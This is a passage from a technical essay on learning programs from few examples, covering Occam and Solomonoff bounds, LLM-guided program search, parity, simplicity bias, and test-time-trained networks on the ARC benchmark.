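Here p(f) is the prior probability of program f. If all 2^100 programs of 100 bits are equally likely, this formula reduces to the earlier one. But suppose the learner expects puzzles about symmetry, and gives "complete the symmetrical pattern" a prior probability of one in eight. That rule then counts as three bits, however long its code is, and needs about 100 examples, compared with 1,450 for a typical 100-bit program. The learner must choose its prior before seeing the examples, because otherwise it could give a high probability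 to any rule that happened to fit them.

Under this theorem, a better prior narrows the gap but can't close it. Even a rule with a prior probability of 1 would need 60 examples, because it takes that many random checks to establish with 95 percent confidence that a rule is right 95 percent of the time. To learn from only three, the learner has to assume that its prior accurately describes the puzzles people set. Suppose the right rule has a prior probability of 1/8, and all the wrong rules that fit the three pairs have a combined prior probability of 1/80. By Bayes' rule, the right rule then has a probability of 10/11, though that figure is only as reliable as the prior.

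The other possible reason is the size of the outputs. With yes-or-no labels, a program unrelated to the right rule still matches each label half the time, so each example rules out only half of such programs. A 4 by 4 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^16 ways. A program that filled it at random would have a 1 in 10^16 chance of matching the correct grid, so one grid rules out as many such programs as about 53 yes-or-no labels. Only one random program in 10^48 would match three such grids, and there are only about 10^30 programs of 100 bits.

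Large outputs help less than they would if programs filled grids at random, because many short programs copy most of the input, as many correct rules do. Large outputs also don't help rule out programs that are wrong on only a few inputs. A program that is right on 95 percent of inputs will pass three random examples 86 percent of the time, whether the output is a single bit or 900 cells. Ruling it out takes an example chosen to show where it fails. ARC's demonstrations may well include such examples, since their designer wants solvers to be able to find the rule. The theorem assumes that examples are drawn at random.

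Chan and Cotterell put the prior and the size of the outputs into one formula, for a learner that can choose inputs and ask for the correct outputs. If every answer carries at least γ bits of information, a learner looking for a program with prior probability p needs at most about

(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

questions. With a p of 2^−100, that is 100 questions at one bit each, but only four at 33 bits each. The learner will end up with the wrong program, however, if a rival with a higher prior probability agrees with every answer.

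The method was tested on 1,114 hidden Python functions, with language models supplying the prior. It beat a language model that chose its own questions in most settings, but the best accuracy was 41.5 percent. Overconfidence was part of the trouble. The program that a model initially rated most probable was correct far less often than that probability implied.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff took the idea of a prior over programs to its limit. His theory concerns a learner that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts each one before seeing it. The learner considers every program that a universal computer can run, and gives a program p that is ℓ(p) bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)). The prior probability of a sequence x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

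M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

This is also the probability that the computer will print x first if its program is generated by coin flips. To find the probability that a particular symbol comes next, the learner divides the total weight of the programs that print x followed by that symbol by the total weight of all programs that print x.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state the main guarantee. Let μ be the true source of the sequence, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Then:

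Σ_t E[ Σ_a ( M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The left side takes the squared gap between the predicted and true probability of each symbol a, given the sequence so far, and adds up the expected values over all time steps t. This sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms, so the gaps must shrink towards zero.

The simplest case is a program of N bits that prints a sequence of 0s and 1s without any randomness. This program always contributes 2^(−N) to M(x), so M(x) can never fall below that value. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so M(x) falls by at least half. Since M(x) starts no higher than 1, the learner can make at most N mistakes, even if the sequence never ends.

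This guarantee doesn't need independent examples, but it shares a weakness with the Occam bound. The theorem allows up to 100 mistakes on a sequence with a 100-bit program and doesn't limit when they occur. They could all fall in the one grid that the solver has to predict.

Solomonoff's predictor also averages over the programs that fit the examples instead of choosing one. Suppose that in the toy task from the first section, the shortest program that fits the examples is 10 bits long and outputs 3, while three other fitting programs are 11 bits long and output 8. Each of these three has half the weight of the shortest, so together they outweigh it by three to two. If no other programs fit, the predictor would give 8 a probability of 60 percent, while a learner that used only the shortest program would answer 3. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes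 this averaging as the alternative to committing too early to one explanation.

The ideal predictor is transductive by the definition used in ARC research, since it returns the next symbol without stating a rule. This is consistent with Vapnik's advice not to solve a more general problem on the way to the answer. However, the ideal predictor cannot be computed, because no computer can run every program to see what it prints. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that one can still approach the true weights step by step, as more programs produce their output.

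### Preferring, representing and writing programs

The case for learning short programs combines three claims: a learner should prefer simple rules, represent candidate rules as programs, and write out the program it chooses. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The Occam bound and Solomonoff's theorem both support a preference for simple rules. Both measure simplicity using programs, because every rule that a computer can follow can be written as one. But a learner doesn't have to store its rules as programs. A neural network whose weights compress to L bits gets the same Occam bound as an L-bit Python program, as long as the compression method was fixed in advance.

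Goldberg and colleagues also describe a guarantee that doesn't require a short rule. For example, a learner might have to find an unknown upright rectangle from points marked as inside or outside it. The learner keeps only the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest of the inside points, and draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. The coordinates of this rectangle's corners might take infinitely many digits to write down, but those four points are enough to reconstruct it. Because so few examples determine the rectangle, a bound much like Occam's applies.

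A learner that writes out its program can test it on the examples before trusting it, and can store it for reuse, as Chollet's growing library requires. These are serious practical advantages, but a learner can favour simplicity without writing out a program. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), for instance, uses a neural network to approximate the best possible compression of a puzzle.

### What the search costs

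The Occam bound limits how many examples are needed to learn a short program, but not how much computing time is needed to find it. The obvious method is to try every program in order of length until one fits the examples, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs of 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all.

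In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to learn from few examples without exhaustive search. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data. In their system, a language model receives 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs. The system runs each program on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

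The number of proposals such a system needs depends on the chance that any one of them is good. If one in ten is good, then 35 proposals have a 97.5 percent chance of including at least one good program. A blind search through all strings of ten keyboard characters would have to cover about 10^21 strings. The language model can be unreliable as long as it proposes a good program often enough, because the system selects the final program by testing the proposals on held-out examples.

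### Parity and the limits of gradient training

The alternative to searching is to train a neural network on the examples by gradient descent. Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches on several tasks with short rules, including parity, a standard hard case for gradient training.

Suppose each input has 100 bits, of which only ten, in hidden positions, matter. The answer is "yes" if an odd number of those ten bits are 1s. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions, so specifying the right ones takes 44 bits. By the Occam bound, 670 examples are enough to learn this parity rule with an error of 5 percent. About 50 are usually enough to identify it exactly, because any two parity rules disagree on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules.

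The same property makes parity hard for gradient descent. A network that computes the parity of nine of the ten positions is right half the time, no better than if it had found none of them. Because getting closer to the answer doesn't improve the results, gradient descent has almost no signal for how to adjust the model. Chollet's claim that it always has such a signal therefore seems too strong.

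Singhal and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified form of gradient training, in which each example contributes a gradient rounded to b bits. If there are N possible parity rules, training needs on the order of √N / 2^b examples to reduce the error to a quarter. When the rule depends on ten of 100 positions, √N is about 4 million. However, the limit weakens quickly as precision increases. At 16 bits it is only about 60 examples, ignoring constants, so this theorem can't by itself explain why ordinary training fails on the task. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites other studies in which the amount of data or training networks needed to learn parity matched related theoretical limits.

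The experiments give clearer evidence than the theorem. A small language model trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of the ten-position task fitted all of them but was right on only 50.7 percent of new cases. The program-writing system with OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking needed only 200 examples to find a program that was right every time.

| Task, with inputs of length 100 | Best network trained from scratch, 200 examples | Program-writing system, 200 examples |
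|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten hidden positions | 51.3% | 100% |
| Is the string a palindrome? | 51.6% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 80.6% |
| Parity of a SHA-256 hash | 51.0% | 50.1% |

In another test, Singhal and colleagues used training inputs of length 10 and test inputs of up to length 100. On some tasks, including a parity of three positions, the system found programs that were correct at every length, while the trained networks' accuracy fell to chance. Chollet's premise about programs predicts this kind of generalisation.

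Several details limit how far the comparison applies to programs in general. Palindromes, primes and parity are textbook topics, so the language model's training data almost certainly included the rules, and just adding 47 to the number lowered the model's score. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles its input beyond recognition. Python can compute it in a line or two, so the rule is short, but the examples contain no clue to it and the system did no better than guessing. A guided search may therefore fail to find a rule even when the rule is short.

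The system also benefited from letting the language model run code to test its ideas before submitting a program. When GPT-5-Thinking could not run code, the system's score on the ten-position parity fell from 100 to 50.4 percent. When the researchers let it run code but asked for the labels directly instead of a program, it scored 79 percent, so asking for a program also helped.

Parity is also a special case, because each example is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The school method for solving simultaneous equations therefore finds the hidden positions from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Parity shows a weakness in learning a task from scratch by small steps. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that learned from other tasks and now reads the new examples in its prompt, because it takes no gradient steps on them.

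### Simplicity bias in neural networks

Networks are also biased towards simple rules, even when nobody designs them to be. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment on small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and nearly all of them look like noise. The researchers set the weights at random and recorded which function each network computed. The functions that came up often were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten their tables of outputs. When the researchers trained networks on chosen functions, the error on new inputs rose with the complexity of the function.

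*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves a version of this for the perceptron, a single artificial neuron. A perceptron with random weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes settings, unusual in practice, under which the bias breaks down. The bias can also hinder learning. *Sometimes less is more* cites work showing that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn the rule from some specially constructed noisy data sets, including some based on parity.

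Training can strengthen the bias through weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling a network's weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link between small weights and short programs for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. Let K be the length of the shortest program for a function. As K grows, the smallest total weight with which such a network can compute the function, measured in units of the precision, approaches K / log₂ K. A network with the smallest possible total weight is therefore close to a shortest program, though not in a form people can read. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but ordinary training may not find it.

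A trained transformer can also apply Occam's razor to examples in its prompt. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes transformers trained on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. A chain that uses the last three symbols can reproduce the behaviour of any chain that uses only the last one, so data from the simpler kind always fits both. The transformers still identified the simpler kind when it had generated the data. They adapted to each new sequence without changing their weights or writing down a rule.

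Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to approximate Solomonoff's ideal directly. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict the output symbol by symbol. In theory, a network that learned to predict the output of such programs perfectly would make Solomonoff's predictions, within the limits on program length and running time. The network learns from the output of programs but does not produce programs itself.

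Larger networks predicted better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark that the researchers calculated from the programs behind the sequences. The networks never saw these programs. Predictions were worse for sequences generated by longer programs. On a separate family of Markov-like sources, for which the best possible predictor is known, the largest transformer matched that predictor's performance.

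The evidence for general ability was weaker. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. On the Markov-like sources and the algorithmic tasks, transformers trained on sequences of 256 symbols did not generalise to sequences of 1,024. A program for reversing a string works at any length, so explicit programs still have an advantage here.

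Other researchers have extended this idea. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, hypothesise that transformers approximate Solomonoff's predictor better than any other existing method, and discuss evidence for and against this. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) replaces random programs with a narrower set of artificial processes. The resulting network never trains on real text, so it can only learn about a language from the passage it is given.

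Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study how much prediction error a network adds by only approximating the ideal. Suppose its average training loss is η bits above the best possible. Then the extra prediction error is at most about 0.7η on average, with tasks weighted by how often they occur in training. But on a single task with training probability w, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

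Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a task's shortest program is 20 bits long, so w is about one in a million. The average loss is negligible, but the extra error on this one task can reach about 10,000, where the ideal predictor's total error would be below 14. Li and Teng prove that a gap of this order is possible for infinitely many tasks. A predictor can therefore score well on average and still do terribly on rare tasks, which are the ones that matter to Chollet. But if developers devote 1 percent of the training data to a neglected family of tasks, the extra error for that family falls to around 100η, however rare it was before. This gives a mathematical reason to take seriously Chollet's worry that someone could beat ARC by generating enough ARC-like puzzles.

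### Short in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, as "take the largest number" showed in the toy task. Parity can be computed by a short Python program but is hard for a network to learn, which suggests that what counts as simple differs between the two.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and the usual defence of ignoring this is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest programs for any given output differ in length by at most c bits, because a program in one language can start with an interpreter for the other. If c is 10,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a source that has produced billions of symbols, but with three short lists of numbers it can determine the prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence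 of Solomonoff's approach, accepts that for any short sequence and any continuation, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that there is no truly universal prior, and questions whether the theory provides a foundation for Occam's razor or an ideal for machine learning. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a conflict between two standard replies to critics. Defenders answer the objection that the theory depends on the choice of language by saying that all choices agree in the long run. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to approximations that a computer can run. But no computable approximation behaves in the long run as the ideal does, so the two replies can't both be used.

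Li and Teng show that changing the language can greatly loosen the error bound for approximate predictors, even on average. If a network trains on programs weighted by their length in one language and then faces tasks weighted by their length in another, the bound on its approximation error can grow by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the difference between the languages in bits. A difference of 10 bits makes that factor about a million.

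Choosing a prior over programs is much the same as choosing a programming language. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, changing the probabilities of programs is equivalent to keeping Solomonoff's weights and switching to another universal machine. They changed the probabilities to favour programs with more interesting outputs, which became 137 times as common. Someone who designs a DSL for ARC or lets a language model propose Python programs is also choosing which rules will count as short.

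The *Treatise* suggests making the choice of machine matter less by placing a description of existing knowledge before the data. In the extreme case, the learner would read all of science and then the short sequence. With so much data, the choice of machine would hardly affect its predictions. A language model that has trained on a large part of the internet before it sees three pairs of grids is in a roughly similar position, whether it then writes a program or fills in the answer directly.

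## Predicting the output directly

A language model can answer an ARC puzzle the same way it continues a sentence. Someone writes the puzzle as text with the last grid left blank, and the model fills it in one cell at a time. Language models used this way scored poorly on ARC for years. From 2024 onwards, researchers made the method competitive by training the model further during the test, on the examples in the puzzle it was about to answer.

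### From grid to text and back

Language models read and write tokens, which are usually pieces of words. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, by a developer who publishes as mvakde, describes a solver that uses only 14 tokens: ten digits for the colours and four markers for the start, the end of a row, the boundary between input and output, and the end. In the puzzle from the first section, where a single 8 fills a 2 by 2 grid, the input becomes "0, 0, end of row, 0, 8" and the output becomes "8, 8, end of row, 8, 8".

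Writing a grid as a line of tokens obscures its vertical structure. Counting the marker at the end of each row, the cell directly below another comes 11 tokens later in a grid ten cells wide, but 31 tokens later in a grid 30 cells wide. To avoid this, mvakde gave each token three coordinates, two for its place in the grid and one for whether it belongs to the input or the output, so that matching cells have the same grid coordinates. A later version of the solver, described in mvakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, scored 44 percent with these coordinates and 24 percent when the tokens were simply numbered in order.

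The network needs practice on puzzles with known answers before it can solve new ones. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and trained it further on synthetic puzzles. Each puzzle had example pairs, a new input and its correct output, and training raised the probability that the model assigned to that output. The aim was to teach the model to work out the rule behind whatever examples appear in its prompt.

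At test time, the solver puts the real puzzle's example pairs and new input into the prompt, which is the context for the prediction. The probability of an output grid y with n tokens is then a product:

p(y | context) = p(y₁ | context) · p(y₂ | y₁, context) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, context)

In greedy decoding, the solver takes the most probable token at each step. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one wrong cell can cause errors in later cells. The prompt can also be long. Three example pairs of full-sized grids plus a new input make seven grids, or 6,300 cells.

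Akyürek and colleagues' model solved 18.3 percent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in this way. Networks without language pretraining do even worse. *arc tiny transformer models*, a collection of networks on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes one with 50 million parameters that scored 9 percent with greedy decoding. The same network reached 47.75 percent with test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle.

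### Training on the puzzle's own examples

Test-time training means updating a network's weights on the examples of the task it is about to answer. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs, A, B and C. If the solver hides the output of C, A and B become the demonstrations of a smaller puzzle whose answer the solver already has. Hiding the output of A or B gives two more leave-one-out puzzles, and swapping the order of the demonstrations doubles the total to six.

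Akyürek and colleagues had the network take a few training steps on such puzzles before answering the real question. They left the original weights alone and adjusted only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, with a separate adapter for each puzzle. When C is the hidden pair, training reduces this quantity, the loss:

−log p(y_B | x_A, y_A, x_B) − log p(y_C | x_A, y_A, x_B, y_B, x_C)

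The first term rewards the network for predicting B after seeing only A, and the second rewards a correct answer for C. Including the first term brought a small improvement. There is no term for A because nobody can infer a rule before seeing an example of it.

Six practice puzzles are very few, so the solver makes more by augmentation. It rotates or reflects all the grids in a puzzle together, which gives eight orientations, and swaps colours the same way in every grid. The nine colours other than the background can be rearranged in 362,880 ways. Akyürek and colleagues limited the set to 250 practice puzzles per task to save time.

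Augmentation also adds an inductive bias. Suppose each example input has a red shape, stored as 2, and a blue shape, stored as 1, and the output keeps only the red one. "Keep the shape with the higher digit" fits these examples but fails on a copy of the puzzle with the colours swapped. "Keep the colour that the demonstrations keep" works on both copies. By training on both, the solver learns that the digits are only labels, which can't be learned from the original puzzle alone.

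The researchers tested how much each part of the method contributed, using a smaller model with 1 billion parameters on 80 puzzles. Test-time training raised the model's accuracy about sixfold. Without augmentation, the model solved 16 fewer puzzles than with the full method, a drop of 55 percent. It solved 11 fewer when trained on single input-output pairs with no demonstrations in the prompt. It solved 7 fewer when all the puzzles shared one adapter, probably because the puzzles look alike and what the adapter learns from one interferes with what it learns from another.

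### Voting across versions

A direct predictor has no programs to test, so it needs another way to choose between candidate answers. Akyürek and colleagues ran the network on several transformed versions of each puzzle, such as rotated ones, and then reversed the transformation on each answer. They kept the three most common answers within each type of transformation, then held a second vote across all types to choose the two to submit.

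Suppose a network answers eight transformed versions of a puzzle. Three answers are correct, so they match once the transformations are reversed, while the other five each contain a different mistake. The correct answer wins the vote with only three of the eight. Voting therefore works well when wrong answers rarely match each other. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the two-stage vote scored close to an ideal judge that always picked the correct answer if it was among the candidates.

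But agreement among predictions is weaker evidence than a match with the examples. If the network makes the same error about the rule in most orientations, the vote selects the wrong answer. A program with the same error would be rejected if it failed on any of the examples.

### Results with and without a program writer

Test-time training and voting raised the score of Akyürek and colleagues' model from 18.3 to 47.1 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. They then applied their method to the transductive network from BARC, Li and colleagues' system, and the network scored 53.0 percent without generating any programs. Their best-known result, 61.9 percent, also used BARC's program synthesiser. It was slightly above the average human score of 60.2 percent but well below the best, 97.8 percent.

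The synthesiser therefore added about nine percentage points to the strongest purely neural version. Before the new training method, BARC's transductive network solved 42.2 percent of the puzzles that its program writer solved, and afterwards it solved 73.5 percent. Direct prediction could solve many of the puzzles that had seemed to need an explicit program, but it still failed on more than a quarter of those the program writer solved.

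The combined system scored 47.5 percent on a set of puzzles hidden from the researchers, down from 61.9 percent on the public puzzles. The score may have fallen because the hidden puzzles differed more from the training data. The public puzzles had also been online for years, and the researchers acknowledged that Llama might have been trained on them.

A system with the same ingredients won the 2025 contest, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent on the private puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. The team's members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters, building on an earlier winner's test-time training method and adding many synthetic puzzles. Their result is good evidence for the method but little evidence about learning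 from few examples, because the language model and the synthetic puzzles both supplied a great deal of earlier experience.

### Small networks without language pretraining

Some researchers tested how well a network could do when trained on ARC data alone, without a language model. In June 2025, the Singapore laboratory Sapient introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million parameters. Its developers reported a score of 41 percent on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 after training on about a thousand tasks. They attributed the result to a brain-inspired design with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details.

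HRM receives one input grid and a label that identifies the puzzle and how it has been rotated or recoloured, with no example pairs in its prompt. Each label has its own embedding, a list of numbers that training must adjust to represent the puzzle's rule. The developers therefore included the evaluation puzzles' example pairs in the training data, but not the answers to be predicted. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the pipeline, which places each grid on a 30 by 30 canvas, turns it into 900 tokens, and makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. A trained HRM can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, because it has no embedding for the new label.

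ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* tested which parts of this system mattered. HRM scored 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which suggests the public result was not just overfitting, but it scored only 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points of HRM, so the two modules contributed little.

Repeated revision of the answer contributed more. HRM feeds its prediction back into itself to revise it. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from revision during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass.

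ARC Prize also trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out the other 560 tasks. It still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent when trained on all of them. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the evaluation puzzles' examples, and much less came from the other tasks. Augmentation was essential, but 300 augmented copies of each puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000, and 30 came within 4 percent of the best result.

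The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified the idea. It keeps a current answer y and a set of working notes z, both in the form of numbers, and uses one small network f to improve them:

1. Update the notes several times, using the puzzle input x: z ← f(x, y, z).
2. Update the answer from the notes: y ← f(y, z).
3. Repeat both steps, up to 16 times.

TRM reached 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, but mvakde objected that this count leaves out the embeddings. With nearly a thousand puzzles and up to a thousand copies of each, the table of label embeddings can have close to a million rows, and mvakde estimated that TRM has more than 300 million trained parameters in total. A table that large could store a good deal about individual puzzles. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that augmentation and majority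 voting accounted for a substantial part of the released model's score.

TRM is small, but it also needs a lot of training. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), full training takes about 750,000 steps with 768 examples each, while the contest's time limit allowed about 15,000 steps with 384 each, or one hundredth as many examples in total. A contestant would therefore have to train the network on public puzzles beforehand and only fine-tune it during the contest. Later designs improved somewhat on TRM. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for a simplified version, and cites a larger related model, trained for twice as long, that reached 53.8 and 16.0 percent.

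CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, went furthest in removing prior training. It starts with random weights for every puzzle, trains only on that puzzle and gives one answer. Its 76,000 parameters are enough to memorise the data many times over, since seven grids of 10 by 10 cells, for example, contain only about 2,300 bits. CompressARC prevents memorisation by minimising description length, the total bits needed to specify the network's internal code and to correct its errors on the known grids. The blank grid needs no corrections, so the network fills it with whatever follows from its short description of the others.

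This method solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. It used almost no data, but Liao and Gu built in strong priors by designing the network to treat rotations, reflections and recolourings alike. It was slow, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

By contrast, mvakde trained a plain transformer with no revision loop on all the puzzles together, in an hour and a half and for 67 cents. It scored 44 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, so a score like TRM's does not require looping, even though looping helped HRM. Each puzzle had one embedding, shared by all its pairs and altered copies. Removing these embeddings cut the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24 percent.

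Training mvakde's network on each puzzle separately reduced its score to 20 percent. ARC Prize had guessed that HRM would score about 21 percent under the same restriction, because that was CompressARC's result. So roughly half of these networks' performance seems to come from the puzzle's own examples combined with built-in priors, and the rest from training on other puzzles, including those in the same test.

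Critics of mvakde's approach called it unrealistic to train on every test puzzle at once. A person who meets one puzzle at a time has no such advantage, and mvakde accepted that the objection had some merit. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) uses a stricter procedure: a network trains on other puzzles, then adapts to one new puzzle and resets before the next.

An earlier version of mvakde's solver also learned to predict the input grids, including the new input. mvakde got the idea from solving puzzles by hand for three hours and often correcting a hypothesis after seeing the test input. Training on the new input is transduction in Vapnik's sense, where the learner uses the unlabelled cases it has to answer. But in the later version, training on the inputs made little difference to the score, which is unsurprising when there are only one or two new inputs.

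| Network | Training data | Built-in help | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 960 tasks, including the test puzzles' examples | Augmentation, revision loop | 41% public, 32% hidden | 2% |
| TRM | Much the same as HRM | Augmentation, revision loop | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | Symmetries built into the network, penalty on description length | 20% | 4% |
| mvakde's transformer | About 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles' examples | Augmentation, grid coordinates | 44% | 7% |

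In 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher than NVARC, the previous year's winner, with about one fiftieth of the parameters, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. Faisal, who reported the result, did not describe the method or the training data. Because the network was trained from scratch, it did not start from a pretrained language model, but it may have been trained on millions of synthetic puzzles. The score is therefore evidence about network size but not about data efficiency.

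### Do the weights contain a rule?

Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as fitting a network's weights until they represent a program for one task. ARC Prize called HRM a kind of "program synthesis substrate", but classified it as purely transductive because the program stays implicit. If fitted weights count as programs, the success of test-time training supports Chollet's argument. But the argument then loses much of its content, because any network that learned a task would support it.

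A network with fixed weights always computes some function, as Harman and Kulkarni noted, but that function may not behave like the short programs Chollet has in mind. Running the fitted network on the examples it was trained on doesn't settle this, because it could have memorised the answers. A program search also selects programs by their fit to the examples, but a short program is too small to store the grids. A fitted network's success on its own examples is meaningful only if something limits how much it can store, as the penalty in CompressARC does.

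Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, looked for the rule inside VARC, a network with 18 million weights that treats each puzzle as an image to transform. VARC has an embedding of 512 numbers for the task, which is meant to hold the rule. The usual form of test-time training changes the embedding and all the weights together. They found that the embedding often stayed close to its random starting point, and that fixing it there did little harm. The network was adapting to the puzzle mainly through its other weights.

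They then froze the weights and trained only the embedding. To test whether it captured the rule, they made 15 simple rules by combining steps such as "move one cell left" and "grow in all directions". They gave a simple classifier one embedding for each rule, then used it to identify the rule behind embeddings learned from new tasks. It was right every time, compared with 11.3 percent of the time with the usual training and 6.7 percent expected from guessing.

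So a short list of numbers, the embedding, can represent a rule without stating it, separately from the network that applies it. But the embedding alone was enough to solve only 17 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. The others needed changes to the rest of the network or remained unsolved. In a set of tasks about moving a cell different distances, the embeddings let the network handle unfamiliar moves between those it had trained on, but not moves beyond them. A program that moves a cell by a given number of steps would work for any number.

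### Where direct prediction fails

A program can be checked by running it on the examples, but direct prediction has no equivalent test, so a solver may find the right answer without being able to recognise it. In mvakde's work, a single training run solved 44 percent of the puzzles, while 55 percent were solved by at least one of several runs, but nothing in the answers themselves showed which were correct.

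Exact counting causes a different problem. If the output must be a row with one cell for every shape in the input, and there are 17 shapes, a row of 16 or 18 cells looks nearly the same but scores zero. A program can loop through the shapes and add one each time. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token it writes, and in direct prediction it can keep a running total only in its internal activity and the answer itself. Revision loops like TRM's add steps but don't guarantee that each step is exact.

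Akyürek and colleagues found weak evidence of this outside ARC. Test-time training raised average accuracy on 27 language and reasoning tasks from 50.5 to 57.8 percent, but it lowered accuracy on evaluating logical expressions from 85.7 to 80.4 percent. They suggested that such tasks depend on step-by-step calculation, which adjusting the weights doesn't provide. The results are mixed, though, because one of the largest gains was on matching brackets, which also follows a strict procedure. Li and colleagues' matched comparison gives more direct evidence that programs are better at precise calculation and at combining several concepts.

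Puzzles that combine many steps give a network more chances to make an error, as large grids do. This may help explain why all four small networks in the table did so much worse on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles tend to combine several transformations. The newer puzzles are also harder in other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of combining steps alone. NVARC's much higher score suggests that pretraining and synthetic practice can make up some of the difference, but it still left about three in four puzzles unsolved.

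## Writing a program and checking it against the examples

A solver that writes programs can discover that a guess is wrong before it answers. It proposes a program, runs it on the example inputs, compares the results with the example outputs, and keeps, revises or discards the program. When its search time ends, it runs the programs it kept on the test input and submits the most common answers.

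In the puzzle where the one coloured digit in a 2 by 2 grid fills all four cells, suppose the digit is in the top left corner in the first demonstration and elsewhere in the other two. A program that fills the grid with the top left digit gets the first demonstration right but returns grids of zeros for the others. The solver can discard this program, or it can show the failures to whatever wrote it, since zeros where there should be 4s are a good hint about what to repair.

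Although the method of running candidate programs and comparing their outputs with the examples has changed little since 2020, the programs proposed have changed a great deal, and most of the rise in scores came from better ones.

### Enumeration in a hand-made language

Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest, held on the data-science site Kaggle in 2020, without a neural network. His DSL had 142 functions that transform grids, for example by cropping or reflecting them, and his solver tried these functions in chains of up to four. There are about 400 million such chains. The solver saved work by storing the intermediate grids and merging chains that had reached the same result. It solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks.

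Wind supplied the prior in this system by choosing its functions. His rivals did much the same. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* describes entrants who wrote their own DSLs, with tools for finding, rescaling and rotating objects, and criticises this approach for defeating the purpose of a test of generalisation. Four years later the best contest score had risen only to 33 percent.

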